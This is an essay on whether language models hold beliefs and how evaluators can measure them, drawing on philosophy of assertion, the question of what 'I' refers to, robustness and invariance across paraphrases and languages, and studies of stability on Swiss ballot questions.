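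The formula doesn't guarantee that a model's credences are coherent. Suppose it gives a model a credence of 0.80 that the bridge is safe and 0.35 that it is unsafe, perhaps because the model leans towards "yes" whatever the question. The two credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.15. Hofweber and colleagues would call such a model irrational, provided that the norms of rationality apply to it at all, as they do to a person but not to a toaster.

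On their account, whether the norms apply depends on whether the model has beliefs, and they think only some models do. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states only to predict text, and a false state may do this well. So even if a base model represents the world, truth is not the standard for its representations, and they are not beliefs. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can change this, as can selecting the training text for its truth or connecting the model to a camera. Shanahan (2024) similarly argues in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that a simple chatbot can't go over to a pot and see whether it is full of water, but that we need less caution in using the word "belief" as systems gain sight and the ability to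 act.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward what they think is true, which isn't always true. Rewards for correct mathematics and code partly avoid this problem, because a program can check the answers, but no program checks claims such as whether a bridge is safe.

Their proposal has two weaknesses as a way of measuring belief. It assigns a credence to a proposition by asking a question in a particular language, so a model that answered like Pierre would have two credences in the same proposition. It also works best for a model that answers immediately, because if the model reasons first, the final probability of "yes" depends on which line of reasoning it sampled. Evaluators can still use *cr*(*p*) as one indicator among several. Hofweber and colleagues say that a stronger belief should be harder to give up given new evidence, which suggests an independent test.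 If *cr*(*p*) measures strength of belief, then a model shown equally good evidence against two of its beliefs should more often give up the one with the lower value.

### Whether a model asserts anything

Some philosophers think that a model's sentences are not assertions at all. If so, the principle of disquotation would have nothing to work on.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, understands assertion as passing on knowledge by giving one's word. In the ideal case, the speaker cares about getting things right for the listener, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect. Partners in a joint activity who receive this respect owe it in return, and anyone who takes it without giving any is freeloading. But Almotahari holds that we owe no such respect to present-day language models, and concludes that they show us none, so they are not cooperative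 speakers and cannot assert.

The best reply compares a model with an airport loudspeaker. Freiman and Miller point out that when a computer makes a boarding announcement in place of an employee, the message has the same function and passengers learn the gate from it in the same way. If the message isn't an assertion, they call it a "quasi-assertion". Almotahari answers that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models can't do it either, and if it doesn't, it passes on knowledge differently from the way we do.

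For measurement, a different way of learning from what models say may be good enough. Almotahari himself suggests that models might be like reliable clocks, from which we can tell the time although they don't give us their word. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats chatbot speech as make-believe and also connects it with the way we learn from scientific instruments. If we treat a model's report as an instrument reading, we can no longer presume that it is sincere, so an evaluator has to show by testing that it varies with the model's state. Almotahari's premise about respect is also a poor starting point for research on model welfare, where what we owe to models is part of the question.

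Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that models' sentences have no meaning because models lack the intentions needed to give them one. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that she sees the animal, when everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that what she said is false, even though a cricket bat is stuck there, so her intention must settle what she meant, even against the obvious interpretation. Many other words also depend on the speaker's intentions. A boy of 130 cm is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being, so whether it is true to call him "tall" depends on which comparison the speaker intends. Similarly, the speaker's intention settles whether "The bridge is safe" means safe for walkers or for lorries.

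Defenders of models usually reply by appealing to deference. People who have had no contact with Aristotle can refer to him because they use the name as others do, and a model's words could get their reference in the same way. This works better for names than for words like "bat" or "safe", which have several accepted meanings, so that deference alone doesn't determine which one is meant. The user's question often does, and a self-report is nearly always an answer to a question. For example, if the user asked whether something is safe for walkers, "safe" in the reply means safe for walkers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a question can play this role for "tall".

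There is also some evidence that models have states resembling intentions. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude continued a poem after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A pattern for the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". The pattern came before the action and guided it, as an intention does. But planning to write a word is different from intending to mean something by it, so the experiment only weakens the objection.

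*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) also helps to narrow the dispute by separating views that credit models with inferential meaning, or how sentences bear on one another, from views that credit them with reference to things. A model that withdraws "The bridge is safe" after learning that a beam is cracked has some grasp of inferential meaning. An evaluator can use that grasp to interpret the model's reports even while philosophers disagree about whether its words refer to things.

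### "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that"

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that some sentences are absurd to assert even though they could be true. One example is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." It often rains without our knowing, so the sentence could be true, but anyone who asserts "It is raining" presents themselves as believing it, and the rest of the sentence takes that back. Reading the sentence aloud from a worksheet is not absurd, because the reader isn't claiming that it is true. A model's reaction to such sentences should therefore indicate whether it connects assertion with belief.

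Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models, 11 with open weights and Claude Haiku 5.5, with and without reasoning. They selected 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", from candidates generated by a language model, and attributed them to an imaginary speaker called Robin. When Robin added "but I don't believe that", the models generally found the result less sensible than an ordinary sentence and more sensible than a flat contradiction. People rank the three in the same order. Rewording the sentence did not make most of the models more willing to accept it, so they were not just reacting to a memorised string.

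Zheng and colleagues then changed the scenario so that Robin read a line aloud instead of asserting it. A teacher had asked each pupil to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the models responded that Robin's words made sense.

| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The worksheet line, "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
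| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |
| The worksheet line and a harmless comment | +6 | +15 |

The classroom setting did little for the other two sentences, so most of the models were responding to the difference between reading and asserting.

The rest of the study tested whether these judgements come from thinking about what a speaker would say. Each model rated how likely Robin was to use various sentences in each of 12 situations and, in a separate task, how likely each situation was given what she had said. In one situation, Robin believes that something is false despite evidence showing that it is true, like a visitor who has seen the inspection results for a glass walkway and still expects it to give way. Most of the models ruled out her saying "It's safe, but I don't believe that" and rated her likely to say that it was not safe. Yet when interpreting the first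 sentence, many of them judged that Robin was in this situation.

Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting were consistent in every situation. In the others, models sometimes ruled out Robin's saying the sentence in a situation but accepted that same situation as an interpretation. Across model families, this happened in 2% to 34% of the ruled-out situations without reasoning, and in 27% to 58% with it. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, rather than working it out from what assertion requires of a speaker. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its judgement, and that larger commercial models may behave differently.

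The study has little direct bearing on self-reports because every judgement was about Robin. Even in the speaking task, the models were predicting her words and asserted nothing themselves. A model could be bad at this and still say that a bridge is safe only when it believes so. The result does weaken the argument that a model must keep its assertions in line with its beliefs because it never says "*p*, but I don't believe that *p*". A model that had only learned a rule against such sentences would also avoid them.

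A more relevant test would be to ask a model about many bridges in separate conversations, sometimes with "Is the bridge safe?" and sometimes with "Do you believe that the bridge is safe?" A sincere speaker who says yes to one should say yes to the other. If the model's answers to the two questions often differed, at least one question would not be eliciting its belief.

### Who "I" refers to

Suppose a model does assert that it believes the bridge is safe. The report is true only if something has that belief, and we can't tell from the name "Claude" or "ChatGPT" what that something is.

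Šekrst argues that a report is evidence about a machine's states only if its "I" refers to the machine that produced it. Base models fail this condition because they write "I" as whoever seems to be the author of the text. Post-training only partly fixes this. When Šekrst asked a small post-trained model to write its own diary, the model described an ordinary human day, although it could write like an AI when asked to play a fictional one. When she removed the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak, the model mostly stopped describing itself as it had been trained to. She concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious.

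Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, separates the question of who is speaking from whether the speaker really believes anything. He says a system has a quasi-belief that a bridge is safe if, under a suitable scheme, we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes this. Interpretationists offer the same condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term, so his definition doesn't support the claim that models have "only" quasi-beliefs. Keeling and Street think researchers mean statements like "The model is 75% confident" literally. If so, those researchers are attributing more than quasi-beliefs to models. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of conversations and neglects experience. That gap is much more serious when a model reports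 distress than when it reports a belief about a bridge.

Chalmers considers several candidates for what has the quasi-beliefs, and Beckmann and Butlin add two that depend on the character, or persona, a model adopts.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the function that the weights define | stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones |
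| Hardware instance | a machine running the model | one conversation can move between data centres, and one chip can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | the model as it runs in one conversation | the company may switch to another model halfway through |
| Thread | the conversation, through any change of model | may join stretches that have quite different internal states |
| Instance-persona | the part of one conversation in which one persona is active | starts out with access to states formed under an earlier persona |
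| Model-persona | the mechanisms behind one persona, in every conversation | may hold opposite beliefs at once if its conversations contain different information |

What we take "I" to refer to affects whether a report is true. Suppose a user uploads an inspection report that mentions a cracked beam, and the model replies, "I now believe that the bridge is unsafe." A belief changed in that conversation, but it wasn't a belief of the model in the abstract, because the weights are the same as before and the same model may be calling the bridge safe in many other conversations.

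The choice also affects what counts as inconsistency. If the weights are the believer, opposite answers in a French and an English conversation put it in Pierre's position, whereas if each conversation has its own believer, two believers disagree. Asking the same question in 100 fresh conversations would then be more like polling 100 people who had identical upbringings than weighing one suitcase 100 times. The average would still describe how the model tends to answer, but it might not match the credence in any single conversation.

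Chalmers favours threads. Jonathan Birch, by contrast, argues that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because little more than the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next. Keeling and Street (2026) reject his view in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* and argue that the characters themselves have beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that, at each new token, the model draws on stored results from earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens. The number alone doesn't show that anything mental persists, but the rabbit example is better evidence, because the plan formed at the end of one line guided the next. A different model that took over halfway would have to build its own plan from the transcript, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann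 and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

A belief about a particular bridge is usually best attributed to the virtual instance, because the instance takes in the user's information and acts on it. Personas complicate this. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and recorded their activations. In one model, four directions in the activations accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. In all three, the most important direction ran from roles close to the usual assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. A long conversation about the model's own experience could gradually move a model away from the assistant's end, until it claimed to be conscious. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this flexibility as a reason to discount self-reports, since the same model can play characters that claim to be conscious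 and characters that deny it.

Personas can also affect the internal states that evaluators would use to check a report. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which a direction that separated true statements from false ones depended on the persona. In another experiment, a probe for how much a model liked a task gave high readings for creative writing when the assistant was active, and for writing phishing emails when an "evil" persona was active. But models playing historical figures kept their representations of truth largely intact. If a model is playing a Victorian engineer who believes all iron bridges are safe, a truth probe may therefore classify that claim as false, and the engineer's "I believe" is weak evidence of what the model believes. Under a deeper change of persona, the probe's reading might change along with the report. An evaluator should compare a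 report with a probe reading only while the same persona is active.

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that models can also be wrong about whose state they are reporting. If you feel a pain, you can't be right that someone is in pain and wrong that it is you. But if you see a bandaged hand in a crowded mirror, you can mistake it for your own. Zakharova thinks models' reports are always open to this kind of mistake, because they rest on text that would equally support a judgement about another system. One experiment asked models to estimate their own temperature setting. A model could do this by checking how erratic its earlier text was, and it could estimate another model's temperature in the same way. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) catalogues cruder mistakes about identity, in which some early models gave another model's name or credited the wrong company with developing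 them.

A report that rests on public text may still be accurate, as a doctor's reading of their own X-ray may be. Zakharova's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that models introspect than to the claim that their reports can be useful measurements. Some evidence also suggests that a model's statements about itself don't rest on the text alone. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which a Qwen model had drifted far from the assistant persona and asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored activations for the model's own earlier words back towards the assistant persona, without changing the transcript, and asked ten more times. It called itself a "language model" every time. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and they may have only switched the character, without the model examining its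 own state. But the transcript was the same in both conditions, so the text alone can't explain why the answer changed.

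## What agreement across paraphrases and translations can and cannot prove

Pierre's answers about London changed with the language of the question. Suppose instead that a model gives the same answer, that a footbridge is safe, in English and in French, in formal and casual wording, and whichever answer the question lists first. This agreement supports some conclusions about the model, but it may not show that the model believes the bridge is safe. "Invariance" refers to two different ideas, and both involve translation.

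### Changing the scale and changing the question

In the theory that treats measurement as a mapping into numbers, a statement is meaningful only if no permitted change of scale alters whether it is true. For example, if one rod is twice as long as another in inches, it is also twice as long in centimetres. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, treat finding out which changes are permitted as one of the theory's two fundamental problems. Anyone can check whether a statement meets this condition with pencil and paper, without measuring the objects again.

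The other idea is robustness, the agreement of different methods of finding something out. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, traces the scientific tradition of relying on it back to Aristotle. A surveyor who measures a hill's height with a barometer and then by taking angles has to make new observations, and the two results may disagree.

When an English observer labels Ana's state "It will rain" and a French observer labels it "Il pleuvra", they are describing the same state on different scales, and nothing Ana does could make one label right and the other wrong. But an evaluator who asks a model "Is the bridge safe?" and then "Le pont est-il sûr ?" is taking a second reading, and the model may answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Asking in another language therefore tests whether the model's answer is robust to translation.

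A model's figures can agree across paraphrases and translations without making every statement based on them meaningful. If the figures only rank the bridges by how sure the model is of each, it is meaningless to say that the model is twice as sure of one bridge as of another, even if it gives 80% and 40% in every language.

### From agreement to something that tracks content

The argument that agreement is informative runs as follows:

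1. An evaluator asks many questions that differ in their words, answer format and language but have the same content.
2. The model gives the same answer to all of them.
3. This is unlikely to be chance. A model that answered 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would give the same answer to all of them about once in 524,000 attempts.
4. Whatever explains the agreement must therefore respond to something that the questions share.
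5. They share only their content.
6. So something in the model tracks that content.

Scientists have often argued in this way. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* discusses the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown first thought the motion was peculiar to that plant's unusually large pollen, but pollen from other plants moved too. Powdered minerals also moved, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which counted against a vital force as the cause. Almost 80 years later, Einstein's work on molecules explained the motion.

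Brown's experiments were alike in most respects. In Schupbach's view they were still varied in the way that matters, because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left standing. A new test is worth running if the favoured explanation predicts the same result as before and some rival predicts a different one. By this standard, rewording and translation exclude several explanations of a model's answer:

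- **A memorised string.** If the model has only learned to follow one particular sentence with "yes", a new sentence should break the pattern.
- **Option order.** A model that tends to pick whichever option comes first will change its answer when the evaluator swaps the options.
- **A single-word cue.** The word "safe" might prompt a reassuring answer by itself, and the French question doesn't contain it. Names and numbers often look the same in both languages, so a cue such as the name of a famous bridge can survive translation.

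Three other explanations could also account for the agreement. Post-training may have taught the model how to answer questions on the whole topic, like the learned self-descriptions in the two-process theory. The model may have a habit of saying "yes", which would make its answers consistent because "yes" means that the bridge is safe in every version of the question. Or it may have learned the same fact separately in each language. If Pierre had moved to a pretty part of London, he would have called the city pretty in both languages while still believing that Londres and London were different cities.

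Step 5 is too strong because the questions share a topic and a direction as well as their content, as the policy and the habit show. Separate learning is compatible with every step, but then the "something" in the conclusion is two things.

Agreement across paraphrases can strengthen the wrong explanation. Suppose an evaluator is initially 30% confident that a belief explains the model's answer, 30% confident that a memorised string does, and 40% confident that a trained policy does. If the answer stays the same when the question is reworded, and this rules out the memorised string, the evaluator's confidence should rise to 43% (30/70) for the belief and 57% (40/70) for the policy. Both rise by the same factor, so the policy remains the more likely explanation.

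### When many readings share one error

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, describe a case in which agreement between methods misled biologists. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with electron and light microscopes, after preparing samples in several ways, and one researcher reported it in living bacteria. Biochemists purified mesosomes and tried to work out what they did. Most scientists later concluded, partly because of new preparation methods, that mesosomes were artefacts. Stegenga and Menon call this pseudorobustness, meaning that the methods agree but are not independent.

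How much agreement across paraphrases and translations adds to the evidence depends on whether the answers are independent of each other, both when the model has the belief and when it lacks it. Suppose a model is three times as likely to answer "yes" if it believes a bridge is safe as if it doesn't. If its answers to eight wordings are independent in both cases, eight answers of "yes" multiply the odds that it has the belief by 3⁸, or 6,561. If one trained policy produces all eight answers when the belief is absent, they multiply the odds by at most three, the same factor as a single answer.

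Asking a model a question in English and then in French tests the same weights both times. A shared background like this is harmless if it is well understood. Different microscopes can all rely on wave optics, because nobody seriously doubts it. But whether post-training has shaped a model's answers on a topic is usually in doubt.

Schupbach rejects independence as the general standard because Brown's experiments shared most of their possible sources of error and still made a good case together. The dispute makes little difference to an evaluator, since on either account an eighth paraphrase adds almost nothing if a trained policy would give the same answer to it as readily as it did to the other seven.

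### What averaging over wordings improves

A small calculation shows how a measurement can be highly reliable and still a poor guide to belief. Suppose a model states its confidence in the safety of many bridges, each under several wordings. Some of the variation in its figures is stable, because the model rates certain bridges higher whatever the wording. Let this part have a variance of 0.04. The rest comes from the wording, and let its variance be 0.02 for a single question. Reliability is the stable share of the total, so for one wording it is

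0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02) = 0.67.

If the effects of different wordings are independent, averaging over eight of them divides the wording variance by eight, and reliability becomes

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02/8) = 0.04 / 0.0425 = 0.94.

Most test designers would be pleased with 0.94. But suppose that only 0.01 of the stable variance comes from what the model believes about each bridge. The other 0.03 comes from an independent trained policy, such as stating more confidence when the description of a bridge sounds professional. The correlation between the eight-wording average and the belief is then

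√(0.01 / 0.0425) = 0.485.

| Wordings averaged | Reliability | Correlation with belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.408 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.485 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.500 |

Averaging across paraphrases removes the noise from wording, but that noise was the smaller problem. Even with unlimited wordings, three quarters of the variation in the score would come from the policy. This could not be detected from the answers to the paraphrases, because the policy's contribution is as stable across wordings as the belief's.

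The calculation also shows why an evaluator should not rely on the percentage of matching answers. If a model replies "80%" about every bridge in every language, all its answers match, but there is no stable variance between bridges for a reliability coefficient to measure.

### Negation, evidence and entailment

Paraphrases and translations cover only a narrow range of the changes that could test a model's answer. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) follows the philosopher Robert Nozick in arguing that objective truths are marked by invariance across many changes of perspective and circumstance, not by how probable a statement is given a body of text. A lie that appears a million times in the training data becomes a likely output but is still false. This argument concerns whether a model's statements are true, not whether the model believes them. A model that had absorbed the same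 falsehood in every language might sincerely believe it, so its answers would be a good guide to its beliefs even though the answers were false.

Lopez-Paz's warning about narrow tests also applies to belief. A network trained to add three-digit binary numbers may make no errors on them and still fail on four-digit numbers, because many rules give the right sums for three digits. Success on three digits excludes many bad rules, so Lopez-Paz goes too far in concluding that agreement within the observed domain is no evidence about anything beyond it. But that success can't distinguish between the rules that remain. To distinguish belief from the other explanations that remain, an evaluator needs to test changes that alter the right answer.

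Negating a question can reveal a model's habit of agreeing. A model that answers "yes" to "Is the bridge safe?" should answer "no" to "Is the bridge unsafe?", and its two credences should add up to 1. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, and a habit of agreeing has raised both by the same amount, then each is 0.1 too high and the corrected credences are 0.8 and 0.2. Asking only paraphrases of the first question would have left the credence at 0.9. But negation can't correct for training to reassure people about bridges, because a model trained that way will consistently say that the bridge is safe and deny that it is unsafe.

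A model's confidence should fall if the evaluator adds that an inspector has found a crack in the main beam, but stay about the same if the evaluator adds only that the railings are green. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) asks for both stability under rewording and responsiveness to evidence. In one of his illustrations, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a rewording the figures are 0.20 and 0.40, but the total for phrases that mean the case is urgent is still 0.60. He then converts such totals into probabilities with a formula fitted on other cases. In tests on two models, the results were largely stable under paraphrase and responded appropriately to altered evidence, although the order of the evidence still affected them. Dixon is trying to estimate the probability that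 the evidence supports, and he explicitly does not claim to reach a model's "true belief". A model's outputs could yield a good estimate even if the model did not believe it.

A change in the right direction can also be the wrong size. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, study this with a coin whose bias is unknown. An ideal observer who begins with no preference among the possible biases, and has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses, gives the next toss a probability of

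(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

of landing heads. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 0.5. After one more head, the probability rises to 0.6 in the short series and only to 0.51 in the long one. The two observers gave the same answer, but one held it much more firmly.

Li and colleagues measured how firmly nine open-weight models held their estimates by adding new tosses, usually 16, and working out how many new observations the old evidence was worth. They presented the same evidence either as a written-out record of the tosses or as a summary of the counts. For an ideal observer, 64 tosses are worth 64 in both forms. Across the models, they were worth between 20 and 53 as a record and between 9 and 151 as a summary. In five of the six models run locally, a record and a summary that first produced the same estimate led to different estimates after the same new evidence was added.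 Larger models did no better. When the models first reasoned their way to the counts and wrote them down, the 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either form.

Li and colleagues also compared questions that should always get matching answers, such as how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses and how likely the next toss is to be heads. After a model was given a rate of heads, new tosses didn't change its answer to one such question, while in its answer to another, the stated rate had as much weight as 54 observed tosses. Two wordings can therefore get matching answers at first but different ones once the evidence changes. An evaluator should test the paraphrases both before and after giving the model new evidence, and should let the model reason.

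That a bridge is safe for lorries entails that it is safe for bicycles, so a model that believes the first claim should not deny the second, and its credence in the first should be no higher than its credence in the second. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) uses separate quantities for how much a model's output changes when the input changes in an irrelevant way and for how far the model departs from a rule of inference. A model's output can stay the same under every irrelevant change while the model still departs far from the rule.

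Entailment tests can also show whether a model connects facts it learned in different languages. Suppose a model has learned who designed a bridge only from French texts, and where that engineer was born only from English texts. It can work out where the bridge's designer was born only by combining the two facts. If it can do this in either language, its French and English knowledge are connected.

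The table shows how three policies would fare. The last one bases its answers on how reassuring the description of the bridge sounds.

| Test | Always answers "yes" | Always calls bridges safe | Follows the tone of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording and translating the question | passes | passes | passes |
| Negation | fails | passes | passes |
| Evidence | fails | fails | passes if bad news sounds bad |
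| Entailment | fails | passes | passes |

A model that always answers "yes" will pass the entailment test by accident unless the test includes a statement that the model ought to deny, such as "The bridge is dangerous for bicycles".

The policy in the last column is the hardest to detect, because the evaluator has to vary tone and evidence separately. For example, "Happily, the inspectors found the crack in the main beam before anyone was hurt" gives bad news in a cheerful tone. If the model's confidence in the bridge rises, its answer depends on the tone. With enough bridges, the evaluator can estimate how much of the stable variance follows tone and how much follows evidence, which the eight paraphrases could not show.

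A sceptic can always describe a more elaborate policy that would pass all of these tests. But if a model's answers reverse when the question is negated, change as they should with the evidence, and respect entailment across many subjects, the policy behind them already does much of what a belief does. An interpretationist would have little left to dispute if the model also acted on its answers. A representationalist would still want to know what inside the model produces them.

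### Why invariance is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary

Agreement across paraphrases and translations isn't sufficient for belief, since a model that gives the same answer to every question would also agree with itself. Testing whether the model also denies alternatives, draws inferences and revises its answers isn't sufficient either. A model can say in any language that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, deny that he lives elsewhere, infer that he lives in London, and revise its answers after reading another story, all without believing that Holmes exists. Belief differs from pretence in how the model treats the claim when it is no longer discussing the story.

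Invariance isn't strictly necessary either. Pierre is rational, and his answers still change with the language. Sometimes answers change because of how the question is worded. "Sûr" can mean "certain" as well as "safe", and a model with weak French might misread it. Even good paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing. A bridge can be safe enough to use without being free of danger, so a model that answers questions about the two differently may be responding to a real difference in meaning.

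Some differences between wordings are harmless because they are regular. If a model states 10 percentage points more confidence in French than in English about every bridge, its figures vary with the language, but they rank the bridges identically, and an evaluator who knows about the difference can subtract it. Smolin and Wilder's equation allows for such differences. A difference is damaging when the model's French answers rank one group of bridges highest and its English answers rank another, and nothing in the questions explains why.

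How beliefs should change over time is less settled than how they should fit together at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether their standards should include a rule for updating, and note that philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires one. An evaluator therefore shouldn't deny that a model has a belief just because it updates on 64 tosses as if there had been 50. There is stronger reason for doubt if the model's answer doesn't change at all, or changes by very different amounts when the same evidence is presented in another form.

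### One variable or one representation

Agreement across wordings supports the latent-state claim fairly directly. If the answers to eight questions rise and fall together from bridge to bridge, one number per bridge summarises them well, and the added tests help show whether that number behaves like a degree of belief. The representation claim needs more evidence, because several mechanisms could produce the same pattern. For example, a model that stored French and English facts separately would produce it whenever both sets of facts were accurate.

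Researchers can look for invariance inside the network instead. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) defines an invariant feature as one that is stable across paraphrases but distinguishable from the features of sentences with other meanings. In a model with such features, the activations for "The bridge is safe" and "It is safe to use the bridge" would be close together, and those for "The bridge is old" would be further away. This would be evidence that the model represents what the sentences mean, but not that it takes them to be true, because a model has to represent a sentence's meaning to reject it. To show that the model takes a sentence to be true, the feature must also distinguish what the model accepts from what it rejects, and the model must use that feature.

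Li and colleagues' results suggest that even a representation of the answer may leave out how firmly the model holds it. They used steering to give models the same estimate that a record of tosses would have produced. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses erased the steered estimate, but a neutral passage about a town library did not. Li and colleagues conclude that these models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and reread the text to recover how strong that evidence is. If that is right, part of what we would call the model's belief depends on the conversation it is reading, and a probe that correctly read "0.8" from the activations would not tell us how much evidence it would take to change the model's estimate.

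## How stable models' reported beliefs are across wordings and languages

Some models' answers are much more stable than others'. One leading model of early 2026 gave the same answer in four languages on 47 of 48 questions, while another did so on 24. These figures are easy to misread because they also depend on the model's accuracy, how often it refuses to answer, and whether it tends to give the same answer whatever the question.

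### Rewording the question and moving the evidence

Dixon tested how wording affects two small GPT models, using 24 scenarios that each contained evidence about which of three states held. He estimated the probability of each state from the probabilities the models gave to certain phrases. Then he changed the prompt and checked whether the estimate stayed within a margin fixed in advance. He ran each scenario twice, for 48 comparisons per model.

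| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1-mini, estimates within the margin | GPT-4.0-mini, estimates within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence placed before the definitions of the states | 70.8% | 81.3% |

Paraphrasing moved the estimate too far in three of the 48 comparisons for one model and in none for the other. Putting the evidence first moved it too far in 14 comparisons for the first model and nine for the second, although the prompt contained the same information. One likely reason is that a model processes each word using only the words before it, so when the evidence comes first, the model processes it before seeing the question. An evaluator who varies only the wording of the question would miss this effect.

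The models did respond to the content of the observations. When Dixon replaced an observation with one that supported the opposite conclusion, the estimates moved in the right direction in 95.8% and 100% of runs.

Repeating a question reveals much less than changing the prompt. In a separate test with 100 scenarios and five repeats of each, differences between repeats made up only 1.8% and 0.7% of the squared error in Dixon's estimates, and the remaining error was the same in every repeat. An evaluator who checked only the repeats would have found the estimates almost perfectly reliable.

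These results concern probabilities read from a model's output distribution, so they may not hold for the confidence a model states. The state chosen using the phrase probabilities matched a manually audited reference for 88.5% of 200 market reports, compared with 81.5% using the probabilities the model wrote as numbers.

Studies seem to conflict on how much wording affects models' answers to political questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites work by Röttger and colleagues in which changes to the prompt shifted models' results on a political test like a "spinning arrow". It also cites Sakhawat and colleagues, who attribute over 90% of the variance to which model is answering and under 2% to phrasing. These findings could both be right, because if models differ greatly, wording can account for a small share of the total variance and still reverse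 a particular model's answer to a particular question.

### Swiss ballots in four languages

Barmettler gave nine models the summaries of 48 Swiss federal ballot proposals from March 2021 to March 2026 and told them to answer only yes or no. The summaries come from the booklets the government sends to voters, and each model received them in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak regularly. Eight models gave enough answers to analyse.

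| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
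| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

Qwen and Grok have the same score, but Grok's is less impressive because it nearly always votes no. If each model's answers in the four languages were independent, with the yes rates in the table, all four answers would match on about 61% of proposals for Grok and about 12% for Qwen. We can therefore learn far more from Qwen's answers about how it treats particular proposals.

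Llama's problem is mostly in Italian, where it votes yes on 94% of proposals. An evaluator can't correct for this by subtracting a constant, as they could with uniformly overstated confidence, because answers that are nearly all yes hardly distinguish between proposals. The differences between the models' French and German answers also did not match the differences in how French-speaking and German-speaking cantons voted, so the models were probably not reflecting the political views of each language's speakers.

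Barmettler set the temperature to zero, which makes the program choose the most probable answer each time. This largely removes random variation, but it can exaggerate differences between languages in a model's leaning. If "yes" has a probability of 0.51 in German and 0.49 in French, the model gives opposite answers even though the probabilities are almost the same. A much larger shift, from 0.95 to 0.55, would leave the answer unchanged. Comparing the probabilities would show which disagreements are large enough to matter.

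GPT-5.4 may have scored highly because the vote results were in its training data. In German, its answers also matched the actual result on 97.9% of proposals. A model that had memorised the results could repeat them in any language, so its consistency would not be evidence of its views on the proposals. Barmettler calls memorisation the most serious problem for comparisons with the popular vote. To test for it, Barmettler compared votes held before and after each model's release and found no significant drop in agreement with the results. However, Barmettler gives figures for only two models, Command A and Llama, and each had only eight later votes, so the test could easily have missed a drop. It is also weak evidence about GPT-5.4.

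### What happens when a model refuses

Barmettler's consistency figures leave out refusals. If a model answers in three languages and refuses in the fourth, the proposal counts as consistent as long as the three answers match. This makes a big difference for Mistral, which refused about 20 of the 48 Romansh questions (42%). Its score of 50.0% means that the available answers matched on 24 proposals. If those 24 include all the proposals it refused in Romansh, it gave matching answers in all four languages on only about four.

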